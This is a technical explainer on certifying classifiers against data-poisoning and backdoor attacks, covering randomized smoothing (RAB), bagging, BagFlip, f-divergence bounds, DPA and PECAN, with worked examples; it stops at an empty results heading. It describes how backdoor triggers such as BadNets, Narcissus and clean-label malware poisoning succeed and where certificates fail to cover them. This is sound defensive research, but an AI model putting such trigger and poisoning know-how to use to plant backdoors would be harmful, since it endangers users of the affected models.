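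$$h(x+t,D')=h(x,D')=h(x,D),$$

which is the joint guarantee for that particular poisoned dataset. (With RAB's version, the last term would be $h(x,D_0)$, so the argument reaches the clean dataset only if the attacker left the labels alone.)

### A trigger that works without poisoning

The difference between the guarantees is clearest when a model trained on clean data already sends $x+t$ to the target class. Universal perturbations show that such vectors exist, and Zhao and colleagues' video attack started from a patch chosen to have this effect. Suppose $x$ is a 7, the target class is 4, and both $t$ and the changes to the training set are within every limit. The second row of this table is that case, with two others for comparison:

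| Case | $h(x,D)$ | $h(x+t,D)$ | $h(x,D')$ | $h(x+t,D')$ | Finished-model | Training-stability | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | fails | fails | fails |
| Trigger works on the clean model | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 | fails | holds | fails |
| Poison changes the label without the trigger | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 | holds | fails | fails |

(For simplicity, the labels in the training set are unaltered here, so $D_0=D$. "Holds" means only that this attack is no counterexample, since a certificate has to rule out every attack in its set.)

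In the second row, the user gets a 4 for an image of a 7, but a training-stability certificate can still be valid. The poisoning didn't change the label, because the model trained on clean data already outputs 4 for the triggered image. A finished-model certificate is impossible here, since the model's label changes from 7 to 4 inside the ball. A joint certificate is also impossible, because the permitted attacks include leaving the training set $D$ unchanged, and $h(x+t,D)$ already differs from $h(x,D)$.

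A joint certificate is at least as hard to get as a certificate against evasion. If a small change to an input fools the clean model, no joint certificate exists for that input at a test-time radius that allows that change. A training-stability certificate does not guarantee the final label, but it avoids this difficulty, which is a practical advantage if the defender is concerned only with the training data and handles evasion in some other way.

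A competent backdoor attacker is unlikely to cause the case in the third row, because they want the model to look normal on clean inputs. But if the damage is confined to a few inputs, the owner might not notice it in an accuracy test. A finished-model certificate for one of those inputs would then guarantee that the wrong label is stable.

### Certifying from the poisoned side

The joint guarantee defined above applies to every dataset near the clean one, but the defender can't be sure of having the clean dataset. The defender has $D'$ and an incoming input $x'$, either of which may contain the trigger.

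The defender can compute a certificate around the data at hand, $D'$, without knowing which examples were poisoned, because distances are normally symmetric. If $D'$ is within $R$ of $D$, then $D$ is within $R$ of $D'$. The certificate shows that every dataset within $R$ of $D'$, combined with every input within $\epsilon$ of $x'$, gives the same label. These combinations include the clean pair $(x,D)$, so $h(x',D')=h(x,D)$.

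Weber and colleagues rely on this step to prove their theorem on Gaussian noise. The proof starts from the votes that the defender can observe, which come from models trained on the poisoned set and shown the triggered input. It then subtracts the patterns from the training images, and since $-\delta_i$ has the same norm as $\delta_i$, the same limit applies in both directions. A finished-model certificate works this way too. If its radius around a received image is at least $\epsilon$, the model gives the clean version of that image the same label.

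The argument still depends on $D$ being within $R$ of $D'$, which no calculation on $D'$ alone can confirm. It also fails if the certificate does not cover the reverse of the attacker's changes. Chen and colleagues' attacker, for example, added 115 images to a face dataset, so recovering the clean dataset takes 115 deletions. A proof that the label survives up to 115 further additions does not cover the clean dataset, so the defender has to certify against deletions instead.

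If the certificate allows both additions and deletions, with a limit on their total number, the distance is symmetric again. Saxena and colleagues show that dividing such a limit into cases, each with an exact number of additions and an exact number of deletions, can give provably stronger guarantees. The defender then has to keep track of the direction in each case.

Despite this symmetry, the certified radius around the clean dataset $D$ can differ from the radius around the poisoned dataset $D'$. Suppose the label of $x$ is constant for every dataset within 10 replaced examples of $D$, but changes at one that is 11 replacements away. An attacker who replaces 10 examples can't change the label, but the resulting $D'$ may be a single replacement away from a dataset with a different label, so the defender may be unable to certify anything from $D'$. To guarantee a true radius of at least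 10 around every such $D'$, the radius around $D$ would have to be 20. Certified accuracy measured with clean training data therefore bounds the harm an attack can do, but it may overstate how many certificates the victim of an attack could obtain.

An attacker may even try to make certification fail. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes backdoors that make certified robustness collapse on triggered inputs. In one MNIST test at a radius of 0.02, the researchers tried to repair the model by removing the 96 neurons with the lowest average activation, 75% of the total. Certified robustness on triggered images recovered only to 38.0%, compared with a target of 90.8% on clean data. Such a trigger can disrupt a system that refuses to answer uncertified inputs or passes them all to a person, even without producing a certified wrong label.

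### Four limits on the attacker

A joint certificate needs a precise account of what the attacker can do. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe it with a threat vector of four numbers, $(m_p,\varepsilon_f,\varepsilon_l,\varepsilon_{te})$:

- $m_p$ is the largest number of training examples that the attacker may corrupt.
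- $\varepsilon_f$ is the largest change to the features of any one of them, usually measured in an lp norm.
- $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest change to a label. With the usual choice of distance, 0 means that labels must stay the same and 1 means that any label may replace any other.
- $\varepsilon_{te}$ is the largest change to the test input.

A classifier is robust for a given vector of four limits if its label stays the same under every corruption that respects all of them. Each limit is symmetric, so a defender can apply the guarantee starting from the poisoned data. Rose and Oprea also object to the habit of reporting a single certified radius. Allowing larger changes per example usually reduces the number of corrupted examples a defence can tolerate, so they look for the whole set of vectors for which the label stays the same.

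Keeping $\varepsilon_f$ and $\varepsilon_{te}$ separate is useful because attackers do strengthen triggers at test time. The Narcissus attack uses 25 poisoned images with correct labels and makes its trigger three times stronger at test time, so its vector is $(25,\,16/255,\,0,\,48/255)$ in the l-infinity norm. In their own backdoor experiments, however, Rose and Oprea set the two limits equal, at an l2 norm of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. A trigger that used the full Narcissus limits would have an l2 norm of about 3.5 in training and 10.4 at test time.

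The vector can describe a training-stability guarantee if $\varepsilon_{te}=0$ and the starting point is an input that already carries the trigger. Several older defences have this form. Rose and Oprea give the vector $(m_p,0,1,0)$ for Rosenfeld and colleagues' defence against label flipping, because the attacker may relabel examples but not alter the images. Jia and colleagues' bagging defence, which trains models on random samples of the data, has the vector $(m_p,\infty,1,0)$, so the attacker may replace the chosen examples completely. BagFlip, by Zhang and colleagues, has a non-zero last entry and is a joint certificate.

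Rose and Oprea point out that RAB's limit on the total change is strictly outside this scheme, because the attacker may spread the change over the entire training set. With $R=1$ and 60,000 training images, the attacker could change one image by almost 1 or every image by almost 0.004. No choice of $m_p$ and $\varepsilon_f$ describes exactly that set of attacks. A RAB certificate can still cover every attack that changes at most $m_p$ images by at most $\varepsilon_f$ each in the l2 norm, provided its radius is larger than $\varepsilon_f\sqrt{m_p}$, the most that such an attack can change in total. But a vector that contains every attack within RAB's limit would need $m_p=n$ and $\varepsilon_f=R$, which allows a total change of $R\sqrt{n}$, or 245 times the original limit for 60,000 images.

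The vector also leaves out attackers who insert or delete training examples. Taken literally, this excludes both standard attacks, since Gu and colleagues added stamped copies to the training set and Chen and colleagues added blended faces. Saxena and colleagues mostly use a distance that counts additions and deletions, which covers both attacks. It can also cover replacements, counting each as two changes, a deletion and an addition.

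One could write the finished-model certificate as $(0,0,0,\varepsilon_{te})$, with the poisoned dataset as the starting point. The three zeros mean only that nobody changes the training data after the model is finished, so they do not make this the weakest guarantee. The certificate sets no limit on what the attacker did before then, which may include rewriting the training code or the weights, and the vector has no entry for either. The dishonest trainer in BadNets, who controls the whole training process, is therefore outside any threat vector, but a finished-model certificate still applies to the network the customer receives.

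## How do noise and resampling of the training data give a certificate?

A defender who controls the training can add random noise to the training data or resample it, train many models this way, and take a majority vote of their predictions. If nearly all the models agree, a small change to the training data can't overturn the result, and the margin of the vote determines how large a change the result is guaranteed to withstand. This technique, called randomized smoothing, was first used to defend against evasion attacks, by adding noise only to the test input.

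### Noise on a single input

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019. Take a finished classifier $f$ and an input $x$, and add Gaussian noise, which means adding to each value a separate random number from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often on such noisy copies:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_y \Pr\left[f(x+\varepsilon)=y\right],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

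Suppose the most common label has a probability of at least $p_A$, and every other label has a probability of at most $p_B$. Then no change to $x$ with an l2 norm below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the label that $g$ returns. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard bell curve has a share $p$ of its area, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx 2.33$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)\approx -2.33$. With $\sigma=1$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the radius is about 2.33. The certificate applies only to $g$, so the user has to deploy the vote and not $f$ alone.

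The formula works because noise makes two nearby inputs harder to tell apart. The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud around $x$, and the noisy copies of $x+\delta$ form the same cloud, shifted by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the clouds mostly overlap, so $f$ receives much the same inputs in both cases. There is no certificate if the clouds don't overlap at all, which would happen if the noise on each value were uniform between 0 and 1 and $\delta$ shifted any value by more than 1.

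The defender can count how often $f$ gives each label on the cloud around $x$, but can't do the same for every possible $x+\delta$. The proof therefore has to allow for the worst $f$ that would produce the observed votes. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, identifies this worst case. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, in *BagFlip*, illustrate it with noise that has only four possible outcomes:

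| Outcome | Probability before the attack | Probability after the attack | Before divided by after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Suppose $f$ gives the right label with probability 0.95 before the attack. In the worst case, $f$ is right mainly on outcomes that the attack makes less likely. It is right on outcome 3, whose probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and on outcomes 1 and 2, whose combined probability stays at 0.5. The remaining 0.05 has to come from outcome 4, which the attack makes four times as likely, so it becomes 0.2. After the attack, this $f$ is right with probability 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8. Any other $f$ that starts at 0.95 does at least as well, so the right label keeps at least 80% of the votes and wins.

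With Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst $f$ therefore splits the space along a hyperplane perpendicular to $\delta$. After the shift, the leading label has probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$, and every other label has probability at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|/\sigma)$. In this worst case, the leading label stays ahead exactly when $\|\delta\|$ is below $R$.

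Weber and colleagues prove a general form of this result and show that it is tight, meaning that if an attack exceeds the limit, some classifier with the same vote shares changes its label. A real network is unlikely to be that classifier, so its true radius may be much larger, but proving this would take more information than the vote shares.

### Treating the training set as part of the input

This argument applies to any function $f$ that takes a list of values $x$ and returns a label, not only to a neural network that classifies an image. The list can therefore include an entire training set along with the test input, in which case $f$ trains a model on the set and applies it to that input.

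*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* uses a function $f(X,y,x)$, where $X$ holds every pixel of the training images, $y$ holds their labels, and $x$ is the test image. The noise keeps each of these values with probability 0.9 and otherwise replaces it with a different value at random. Each vote comes from a new classifier, trained on a noisy copy of the training set and applied to a noisy copy of the test image. The radius is a number of changed values, which can be any mix of training pixels, training labels and test pixels.

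The experiment used images of handwritten 1s and 7s whose pixels were either black or white. The researchers trained 10,000 small networks on noisy copies of the same 100 images and certified that 36% of 1,000 test images would be classified correctly despite any two changes.

Two changes are very few in a problem with more than 79,000 values. The one-pixel BadNets attack needs three changes even if it poisons a single image: one training pixel, that image's label and one test pixel. The certificate would cover the clean-label version of the attack, but only with one poisoned image. A certified accuracy of 36% is also low for a task with two classes. A function that always outputs 1 would have a certified accuracy of about 50%, because no attack could change its output.

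### How RAB works

RAB treats training and prediction as one function too, but adds Gaussian noise and certifies against changes to the training images only. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Take the dataset as it arrives, possibly poisoned.
2. Make $N$ copies of it. In each copy, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of every image, and leave the labels as they are.
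3. Train one model on each copy.
4. Compute a hash of each model, a short code derived from the model's file. Use the hash to generate one noise vector for that model and store it.
5. To classify an input, add each model's stored vector to it, run the models and count their votes.
6. Convert the two highest counts into bounds $p_A$ and $p_B$ with a stated probability of error, and compute $R$. Return the label if $R$ is at least as large as the assumed attack, and abstain otherwise.

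RAB needs the stored vectors because a model trained on noisy images does poorly on clean ones. A vector derived from the hash is a fixed part of the model, so it doesn't weaken the bound as fresh noise would. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Weber and colleagues found that using these vectors raised certified accuracy at small radii from around 20% to around 80%.

For the proof, the training images together are one long vector, so the radius formula carries over unchanged. The attacker's total change, which is the square root of the summed squared l2 norms of all the patterns, must be smaller than $R$. (Even then, the guarantee doesn't rule out a trigger that works without poisoning.)

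### What it costs to cover many poisoned images

When the attacker adds the same pattern $\delta$ to $r$ images, the total change is $\sqrt r\,\|\delta\|_2$. The largest pattern that RAB can cover therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt r$.

For example, raising every pixel of an MNIST image by 5/255 is a change with an l2 norm of about 0.55. With $\sigma=1$ and class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is 2.33. Seventeen images with this pattern have a total norm of 2.26, which is within the radius, and an eighteenth takes the total just over it. The same radius covers these numbers of images for other triggers:

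| Trigger on a 28 by 28 image | l2 norm | Poisoned images covered |
|---|---|---|
| Any pattern with an l2 norm of 0.1 | 0.1 | 541 |
| Every pixel raised by 5/255 | 0.55 | 17 |
| One white pixel on black | 1 | 5 |
| White 3 by 3 patch on black | 3 | 0 |

Seventeen images are about 0.03% of the MNIST training set. To cover 1%, or 600 images, the defender would need a radius of 13.4 and therefore a noise level of about 5.8, even if the votes stayed as decisive. The votes would actually become less decisive, because noise that large would overwhelm pixel values, which lie between 0 and 1. The Narcissus attack on CIFAR-10 poisons only 25 images, but each pattern has an l2 norm of about 3.5, so their combined l2 norm is 17.4 and the noise level would have to be about 7.5.

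The number of models also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 models vote for the same label, the defender can only conclude, with a 0.1% chance of error, that $p_A$ is at least 0.993. The radius is then at most $2.46\sigma$. The limit is $1.83\sigma$ for 200 models and $3.20\sigma$ for 10,000, so going from 1,000 models to 10,000 raises it by only 30%. Weber and colleagues observed that certified accuracy falls suddenly to zero at a certain radius, and this limit is probably the reason.

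### RAB's results

Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on small poisoned datasets. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 they used 0.1% of the training data, or 60 and 50 images respectively. The attacker could change these images but not the data used for pretraining. They trained 1,000 models for each of these two datasets and 200 for ImageNette. They tested a single-pixel trigger, a four-pixel trigger and a blended noise pattern, each with an l2 norm of 0.1.

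| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary model | Clean accuracy, RAB | Accuracy under attack, RAB | Certified accuracy, RAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93% | 93% | 40–41% | 23–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59–61% | 57% | 43% | 24–25% |
| ImageNette | 93–95% | 92% | 30–39% | 9–16% |

The last two columns include only triggered images that fooled the ordinary model, so that model scores 0% on them. RAB's certificates covered about a quarter of the successful attacks on the two small datasets, with little loss of clean accuracy. Activation clustering, a defence without proofs that removes training images with unusual internal activations, got more of these images right on MNIST (57–64%) and ImageNette (45–54%) but fewer on CIFAR-10 (27–31%).

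The paper's appendix gives results at several radii for models trained with differentially private gradient descent, which limits the influence of each example. Weber and colleagues had expected this to make the models more stable, but it did not significantly improve certified accuracy over ordinary training. These are the results for a blended pattern with an l2 norm of 0.1, added to 2% of the training images. The first number in each cell is the certified rate, the share of inputs whose radius is large enough. The number in brackets is the certified accuracy, which also requires the label to be correct.

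| Dataset | Noise | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 99.8% (99.8%) | 99.7% (99.7%) | 98.5% (98.5%) | 67.4% (67.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91.8% (75.8%) | 81.7% (69.3%) | not given | not given |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 74.4% (69.0%) | 47.6% (45.8%) | not given | not given |

These figures look much better than the certified accuracies above because they include the many images on which the attack failed. The appendix lists attack success rates of 0.2% on MNIST, 12.9% on CIFAR-10 and 3.0% on ImageNet for this pattern, so most of the certificates concern an attack that rarely succeeded.

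One attack in the appendix worked well, succeeding 95.7% of the time. It added a single-pixel trigger with a norm of 1.0 to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. With noise of 0.5, RAB's certified rate at radius 0.5 was 71.5%, but its certified accuracy was only 44.0%, so more than a quarter of the inputs had a certificate for a wrong label. Certificates at that radius also didn't cover this attack, because adding the trigger to even one training image changes the data by 1.0, which is more than 0.5.

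More noise extends the certified radius for inputs on which the models still agree, but it also makes training harder, so fewer inputs have a certificate at small radii.

### Training on random subsets

RAB includes every poisoned image in every training set, and noise is its only protection. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, leaves most of the poisoned images out of each training set. The defender draws $k$ examples at random, with replacement, from the $n$ available and trains a model on this "bag". The defender repeats this many times and takes a vote among the models. Jia, Cao and Gong published a certificate for this vote in 2021.

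If the attacker has replaced $m$ of the $n$ examples, a bag contains none of them with probability $(1-m/n)^k$. For 50 draws and 1% poison this is $0.99^{50}\approx 0.605$, so 39.5% of bags contain at least one poisoned example. In the worst case, all models trained on those bags would have voted for the leading label on clean data, and now vote for the runner-up. The leader loses 0.395 of the vote and the runner-up gains 0.395. The leader's margin in the observed vote must therefore exceed

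$$2\left(1-(1-m/n)^k\right)\approx 0.79 .$$

A margin can't be greater than 1, so with 50 draws the method can't certify anything once the attacker has replaced more than 1.38% of the examples. With 100 draws the limit is 0.69%. Smaller bags raise the limit, but a model trained on 50 images is usually weak, and weak models seldom give a margin of 0.79.

The calculation assumes nothing about the poisoned examples, which may carry a faint pattern, a large patch or a false label. It compares against the true clean dataset, including its labels. But bagging adds no noise to the test input, so it doesn't certify that the predicted label stays the same when the attacker adds a trigger to that input.

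### BagFlip

Zhang and colleagues combine bagging with random flips to get a joint certificate. The defender draws a bag of $k$ examples with replacement, then flips each feature in it to another value with some probability. The labels and the test input's features can flip in the same way. The final label is again the majority vote of many models, each with its own bag and flips.

Bagging limits how many poisoned examples a model trains on, and random pixel flips make those examples harder to tell from clean ones. Suppose pixels are black or white and each keeps its colour with probability 0.9. A white trigger pixel on a black background then stays white in 90% of noisy copies, while the same pixel turns white by chance in 10% of noisy copies of the clean image. The trigger is therefore a less reliable signal during training, and also at test time, because the test input's pixels are randomly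 flipped too.

The certificate applies to an attacker who can modify up to $r$ training examples, changing at most $s$ features in each. A changed label counts as one feature. The attacker can also change up to $s$ features of the test input. Setting $s=2$ covers the one-pixel BadNets attack when it alters existing images, because the attack changes one pixel and the label in each poisoned example, and one pixel at test time.

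The hard part is the Neyman–Pearson calculation, because the number of possible noisy bags grows exponentially. Zhang and colleagues group the bags by two numbers:

- $c$, the number of poisoned examples that the bag contains;
- $t$, the number of places where the noisy data differ from the clean data, minus the number where they differ from the poisoned data.

All outcomes in a group have the same ratio between their probability before the attack and their probability after it, and this ratio depends only on $t$. The number of groups is at most proportional to $k^2d$ for inputs with $d$ features. The program can go through the groups in order of their ratios, as in the example with four outcomes, and search for the largest $r$ at which the right label keeps more than half of the vote. Some probabilities are too small for a computer's usual number format, so the program stores them as exact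 fractions.

In tests on images and malware detection, BagFlip did at least as well as earlier methods against attacks that don't change the test input, and better against backdoors. Zhang and colleagues call the certificates from both RAB and the 2020 pilot study with 1s and 7s "practically ineffective", and attribute this to the large number of dimensions.

BagFlip suits small patches better than faint patterns because it measures a change by the number of features altered. A shift of 5/255 on every pixel of an MNIST image alters all 784 features, so it counts as the largest possible change. Rose and Oprea point out that a limit on the l1, l2 or l-infinity norm doesn't limit how many pixels change, so against such attacks BagFlip certifies no more than plain bagging. BagFlip also treats a label as another feature, which requires features and labels to have the same number of possible values.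 For example, it can't certify against changed labels when the pixels are black and white and there are ten classes.

### Combining several kinds of noise

Each of these methods needed its own proof. Rose and Oprea give a general way to derive a certificate for any combination of random subsets, feature noise, label noise and noise on the test input. The certificate covers any attack within the four limits of their threat vector.

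The recipe measures how far an attack can shift the distribution of the noisy data. For this it uses f-divergences, a family of measures of the difference between two probability distributions $\nu'$ and $\nu$:

$$D_f(\nu'\|\nu)=\mathbb E_{\nu}\left[f\!\left(\frac{d\nu'}{d\nu}\right)\right],$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, and the fraction is the ratio of the two probabilities at each outcome. The simplest example is the total variation distance, with $f(u)=\tfrac12|u-1|$. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event.

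A vote for a particular label is such an event. If the total variation distance is at most $\tau$, the leading label can lose at most $\tau$ of the vote and the runner-up can gain at most $\tau$. The defender therefore has a certificate if the margin exceeds $2\tau$.

Computing $\tau$ looks hopeless at first, because there are $n^k$ possible bags. But an f-divergence between two mixtures is never greater than the average of the divergences between their matching parts. The defender can therefore match each clean bag with its poisoned version, and every bag with the same number $s$ of poisoned examples has the same bound. For 50 draws, that leaves 51 terms. With Gaussian noise on the training features and the test input, the bound is

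$$\tau=\sum_{s=0}^{k}\binom{k}{s}\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^s\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^{k-s}\left[2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,\varepsilon_f^2+\varepsilon_{te}^2}}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right],$$

where $\varepsilon_f$ limits the l2 change to each poisoned image and $\varepsilon_{te}$ limits the l2 change to the test image.

Take 50 draws, 1% poison, changes of norm 1 to both kinds of image, and noise of 1:

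| Poisoned examples in the bag | Probability | Distance for such a bag | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.605 | 0.383 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 0.306 | 0.521 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.614 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.683 | 0.008 |
| 4 or more | 0.002 | at least 0.736 | 0.001 |

Before rounding, the products add up to about 0.447, so the margin must exceed 0.89. If only two labels get votes, the leader needs about 94.7% of them. Most of this requirement comes from the trigger on the test image, which produces a distance of 0.383 even if the bag contains no poison. If the test image is unchanged, $\tau$ falls to 0.165 and a margin of 0.33 is enough, compared with 0.79 for bagging without noise.

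Total variation makes the arithmetic easy, but on its own it gives weaker certificates than necessary. For a single input and a change of norm $\sigma$, the leading label needs 88.3% of a two-way vote under total variation, but only 84.1% under the exact Gaussian formula. Rose and Oprea also use hockey-stick divergences, which measure how far one distribution exceeds $\beta$ times the other. If the defender knows these divergences exactly for every $\beta$, they give the same certificate as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Averaging over bags may lose some precision, although Rose and Oprea's method reproduced BagFlip's certificates exactly in the cases that BagFlip handles.

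### When a limit on each change helps

The feature limit $\varepsilon_f$ is useful only if the noise is large enough to mask a change of that size. On MNIST with noise of 0.5, Rose and Oprea found that limiting each change to an l2 norm of 1 let the defender certify against substantially more poisoned examples. At a limit of 2, the result was almost the same as for plain bagging, where the attacker may replace an image completely.

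The formula explains why. Keep 50 draws and 1% poison, set the noise to 0.5, and leave the test image unchanged:

| Limit on the change to each poisoned image | Bound $\tau$ | Margin required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.165 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.285 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.381 | 0.76 |
| None (plain bagging) | 0.395 | 0.79 |

A change of norm 2 is four times the noise level of 0.5, so a poisoned image remains easy to distinguish from the clean one, and each bag that contains it counts as almost entirely lost. A white 3 by 3 patch on black has a norm of 3, so the same noise would help even less against it. Stronger noise would hide larger changes but make the models less accurate. For large triggers, Rose and Oprea recommend bagging with no feature noise.

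They also compared their method with RAB on clean-label backdoors that change both the training images and the test image. On a version of MNIST with only 1s and 7s, and a limit of 1 on each change, RAB's certified accuracy was trivial once more than 0.5% of the training set was poisoned. Their method's certified accuracy was still above 45% when 2% was poisoned.

RAB's collapse follows from its formula. On the full MNIST training set, 0.5% is 300 images, and 300 changes of norm 1 have a total norm of 17.3, more than seven times the radius of 2.33 in the earlier example. With bagging, the average bag holds only $km/n$ poisoned examples, or 0.5 for 50 draws and 1% poison, so far less noise is enough. However, the comparison uses Rose and Oprea's kind of limit, which RAB was not built for. And 45% is again slightly less than a constant answer would score on two classes, so the result is better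 evidence against RAB than it is evidence that the new method is ready for use.

Their other experiments suggest the best noise depends on the attack. Gaussian noise gave the best certificates for attacks limited in the l2 or l-infinity norm. Uniform noise was competitive only for attacks limited in the l1 norm with less than about 1.2% poison. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, was marginally better than Gaussian noise in the l1 norm from 1.5% poison upwards.

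Label noise was harder to use. It improved on plain bagging only in the two-class tasks, where strong feature and label noise together gave certificates for up to 3.5% poison on the 1s and 7s. Flipping a label trains the model on a wrong answer, while adding noise to an image leaves most of its content visible.

### The cost in trained models

Every vote in these methods requires a separately trained model. RAB's main experiments used 1,000 models for each small dataset, the 2020 pilot study used 10,000, and Rose and Oprea used 10,000 for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Classifying one image requires running all the models. With bagging, each model takes little compute to train because it uses only the examples in its bag.

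The defender can reuse the same models for every test input, but then has to divide the permitted chance of error among the inputs. For example, a total chance of error of 0.1% over 1,000 inputs leaves 0.0001% for each. The smaller allowance lowers the bound on $p_A$, so the defender needs more models to make up for it.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers avoid the problem because they have no model to train. They give an input the most common label among the $K$ training examples closest to it. Weber and colleagues found a way to compute the vote shares under Gaussian noise exactly when distances are rounded to a fixed number of levels. Their program took 2.5 seconds per input with $K=3$.

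On a dataset of spam emails, the exact method certified 33–42% of the triggered emails that had fooled an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier. On MNIST, it certified less than 2% of the triggered images that had fooled such a classifier, because raw pixel distances don't reliably indicate which digit an image shows.

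## How do split data, private training and bounds on the training run give a certificate?

Randomized smoothing estimates a vote from a sample of models, so its certificates have a chance of error. A defender can avoid this by splitting the training data with a fixed rule and training one model on each part. The vote is then an exact count, and adding one poisoned example can affect only one model. Other methods limit the poison's influence on the training run, either by adding noise to every weight update or by computing bounds on all the weights an attacker could produce.

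### Deep Partition Aggregation

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi published in 2021, works as follows:

1. Compute a hash of each training example and use it to assign the example to one of $N$ parts. The hash depends only on that example, so adding or deleting one example never moves another.
2. Train one model on each part with a fixed random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
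3. To classify an input, run all the models and return the label with the most votes. Break ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the label that comes first in the list.

An attacker who adds or deletes one example changes one part of the data, and so at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up. Suppose that 70 of 100 models vote for the leading label, 20 for the runner-up and 10 for other labels. After 25 changes, the count could be 45 to 45. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to stay the same for up to 25 changes if ties go to the leading label, but only up to 24 if they go to the runner-up.

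Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the attacker deletes it from one part and may insert the new one into another. The certificate here covers 12 replacements. The BadNets attack adds stamped copies without deleting anything, so each copy counts as one change.

As with bagging, the poisoned examples can have any content and any label. Since the count involves no sampling, the defender can also certify any number of inputs with the same models. However, each model trains on only a small share of the data. If MNIST's 60,000 images are split among 100 models, each trains on about 600, and even a unanimous vote covers at most 50 changes. With 3,000 models the limit rises to 1,500 changes, but each model trains on only about 20 images.

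### Why a trigger defeats the count

The argument assumes that a model trained on a clean part keeps its vote, but this is certain only if the test input stays the same. A trigger changes the input to all 100 models. If it moves 26 of the leader's 70 votes to the runner-up, the count becomes 44 to 46 and the label changes, even if no training data is poisoned. This could well happen, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal perturbation for one network often fools others, and models trained on parts of the same dataset are probably more alike than the networks they tested.

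For a triggered input, DPA therefore gives only a training-stability certificate, $h(x+t,D')=h(x+t,D)$, although a stronger one than RAB's because it also covers altered labels.

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) measured how much this matters on EMBER, a malware dataset with 600,000 training files, each described by 2,351 features. The attacker altered up to three features in 0.1% of the training files, choosing harmless programs and leaving their labels correct. The model learns to treat the altered values as a sign of harmless software, and the attacker then gives malware the same values. With the training data split into 3,000 parts, DPA wrongly certified 2.0% of malware as harmless without the trigger and 24.9% with it.

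These wrong certificates are still valid by DPA's definition. They cover 0.1% poisoning, so the same models trained on clean data would also have classified those files as harmless. The trigger would therefore apparently have worked on about a quarter of the malware without any poisoning. This is plausible because the attack selects features already important to the classifier.

### PECAN

PECAN keeps the split and the vote but also tries to certify each model against the trigger. The defender chooses the set of changes that a trigger may make, such as changes to any three features or changes within an l-infinity ball. For each input, PECAN uses CROWN-IBP to compute bounds on each model's output and try to prove that the model gives the same label throughout that set. If the proof fails, the model abstains.

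Let $N_1$ be the number of certified votes for the leader, $N_2$ the number of certified votes for the runner-up, and $N_3$ the number of abstentions. Write $b=1$ if a tie would go to the runner-up and $b=0$ otherwise. The certified number of changes to the training set is

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{N_1-N_2-N_3-b}{2}\right\rfloor .$$

The rule treats every model without a proof as a possible vote for the runner-up. With $r$ poisoned examples, the leader is guaranteed only $N_1-r$ votes, since each example can take one away, while the runner-up could have up to $N_2+r+N_3$. If the numerator is negative, there is no certificate. Without abstentions, the formula is the same as DPA's.

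In the 70–20 example, with ties going to the leader, the effect of an abstention depends on which model abstains:

| Models that abstain | $N_1$ | $N_2$ | $N_3$ | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| 10 of the runner-up's | 70 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| All 10 that chose other labels | 70 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 of the leader's | 60 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 25 of the leader's | 45 | 20 | 25 | 0 |

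The certificate in the last row covers the trigger but no poison. If one more of the leader's models abstains, there is no certificate.

As printed, the rule can certify too many changes when there are more than two labels. The proof assumes that the runner-up is always the rival most able to overtake the leader, but $N_2$ counts only the runner-up's certified votes. If all 20 of the runner-up's models abstain, the rule gives $(70-0-20)/2=25$ changes. But a third label with 10 certified votes could gain the 20 abstaining models and 25 of the leader's, and win by 55 to 45. Setting $N_2$ to the largest certified count of any rival corrects this and gives 20 changes. Malware detection has only two labels, so the problem doesn't affect the EMBER results.

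### PECAN's results

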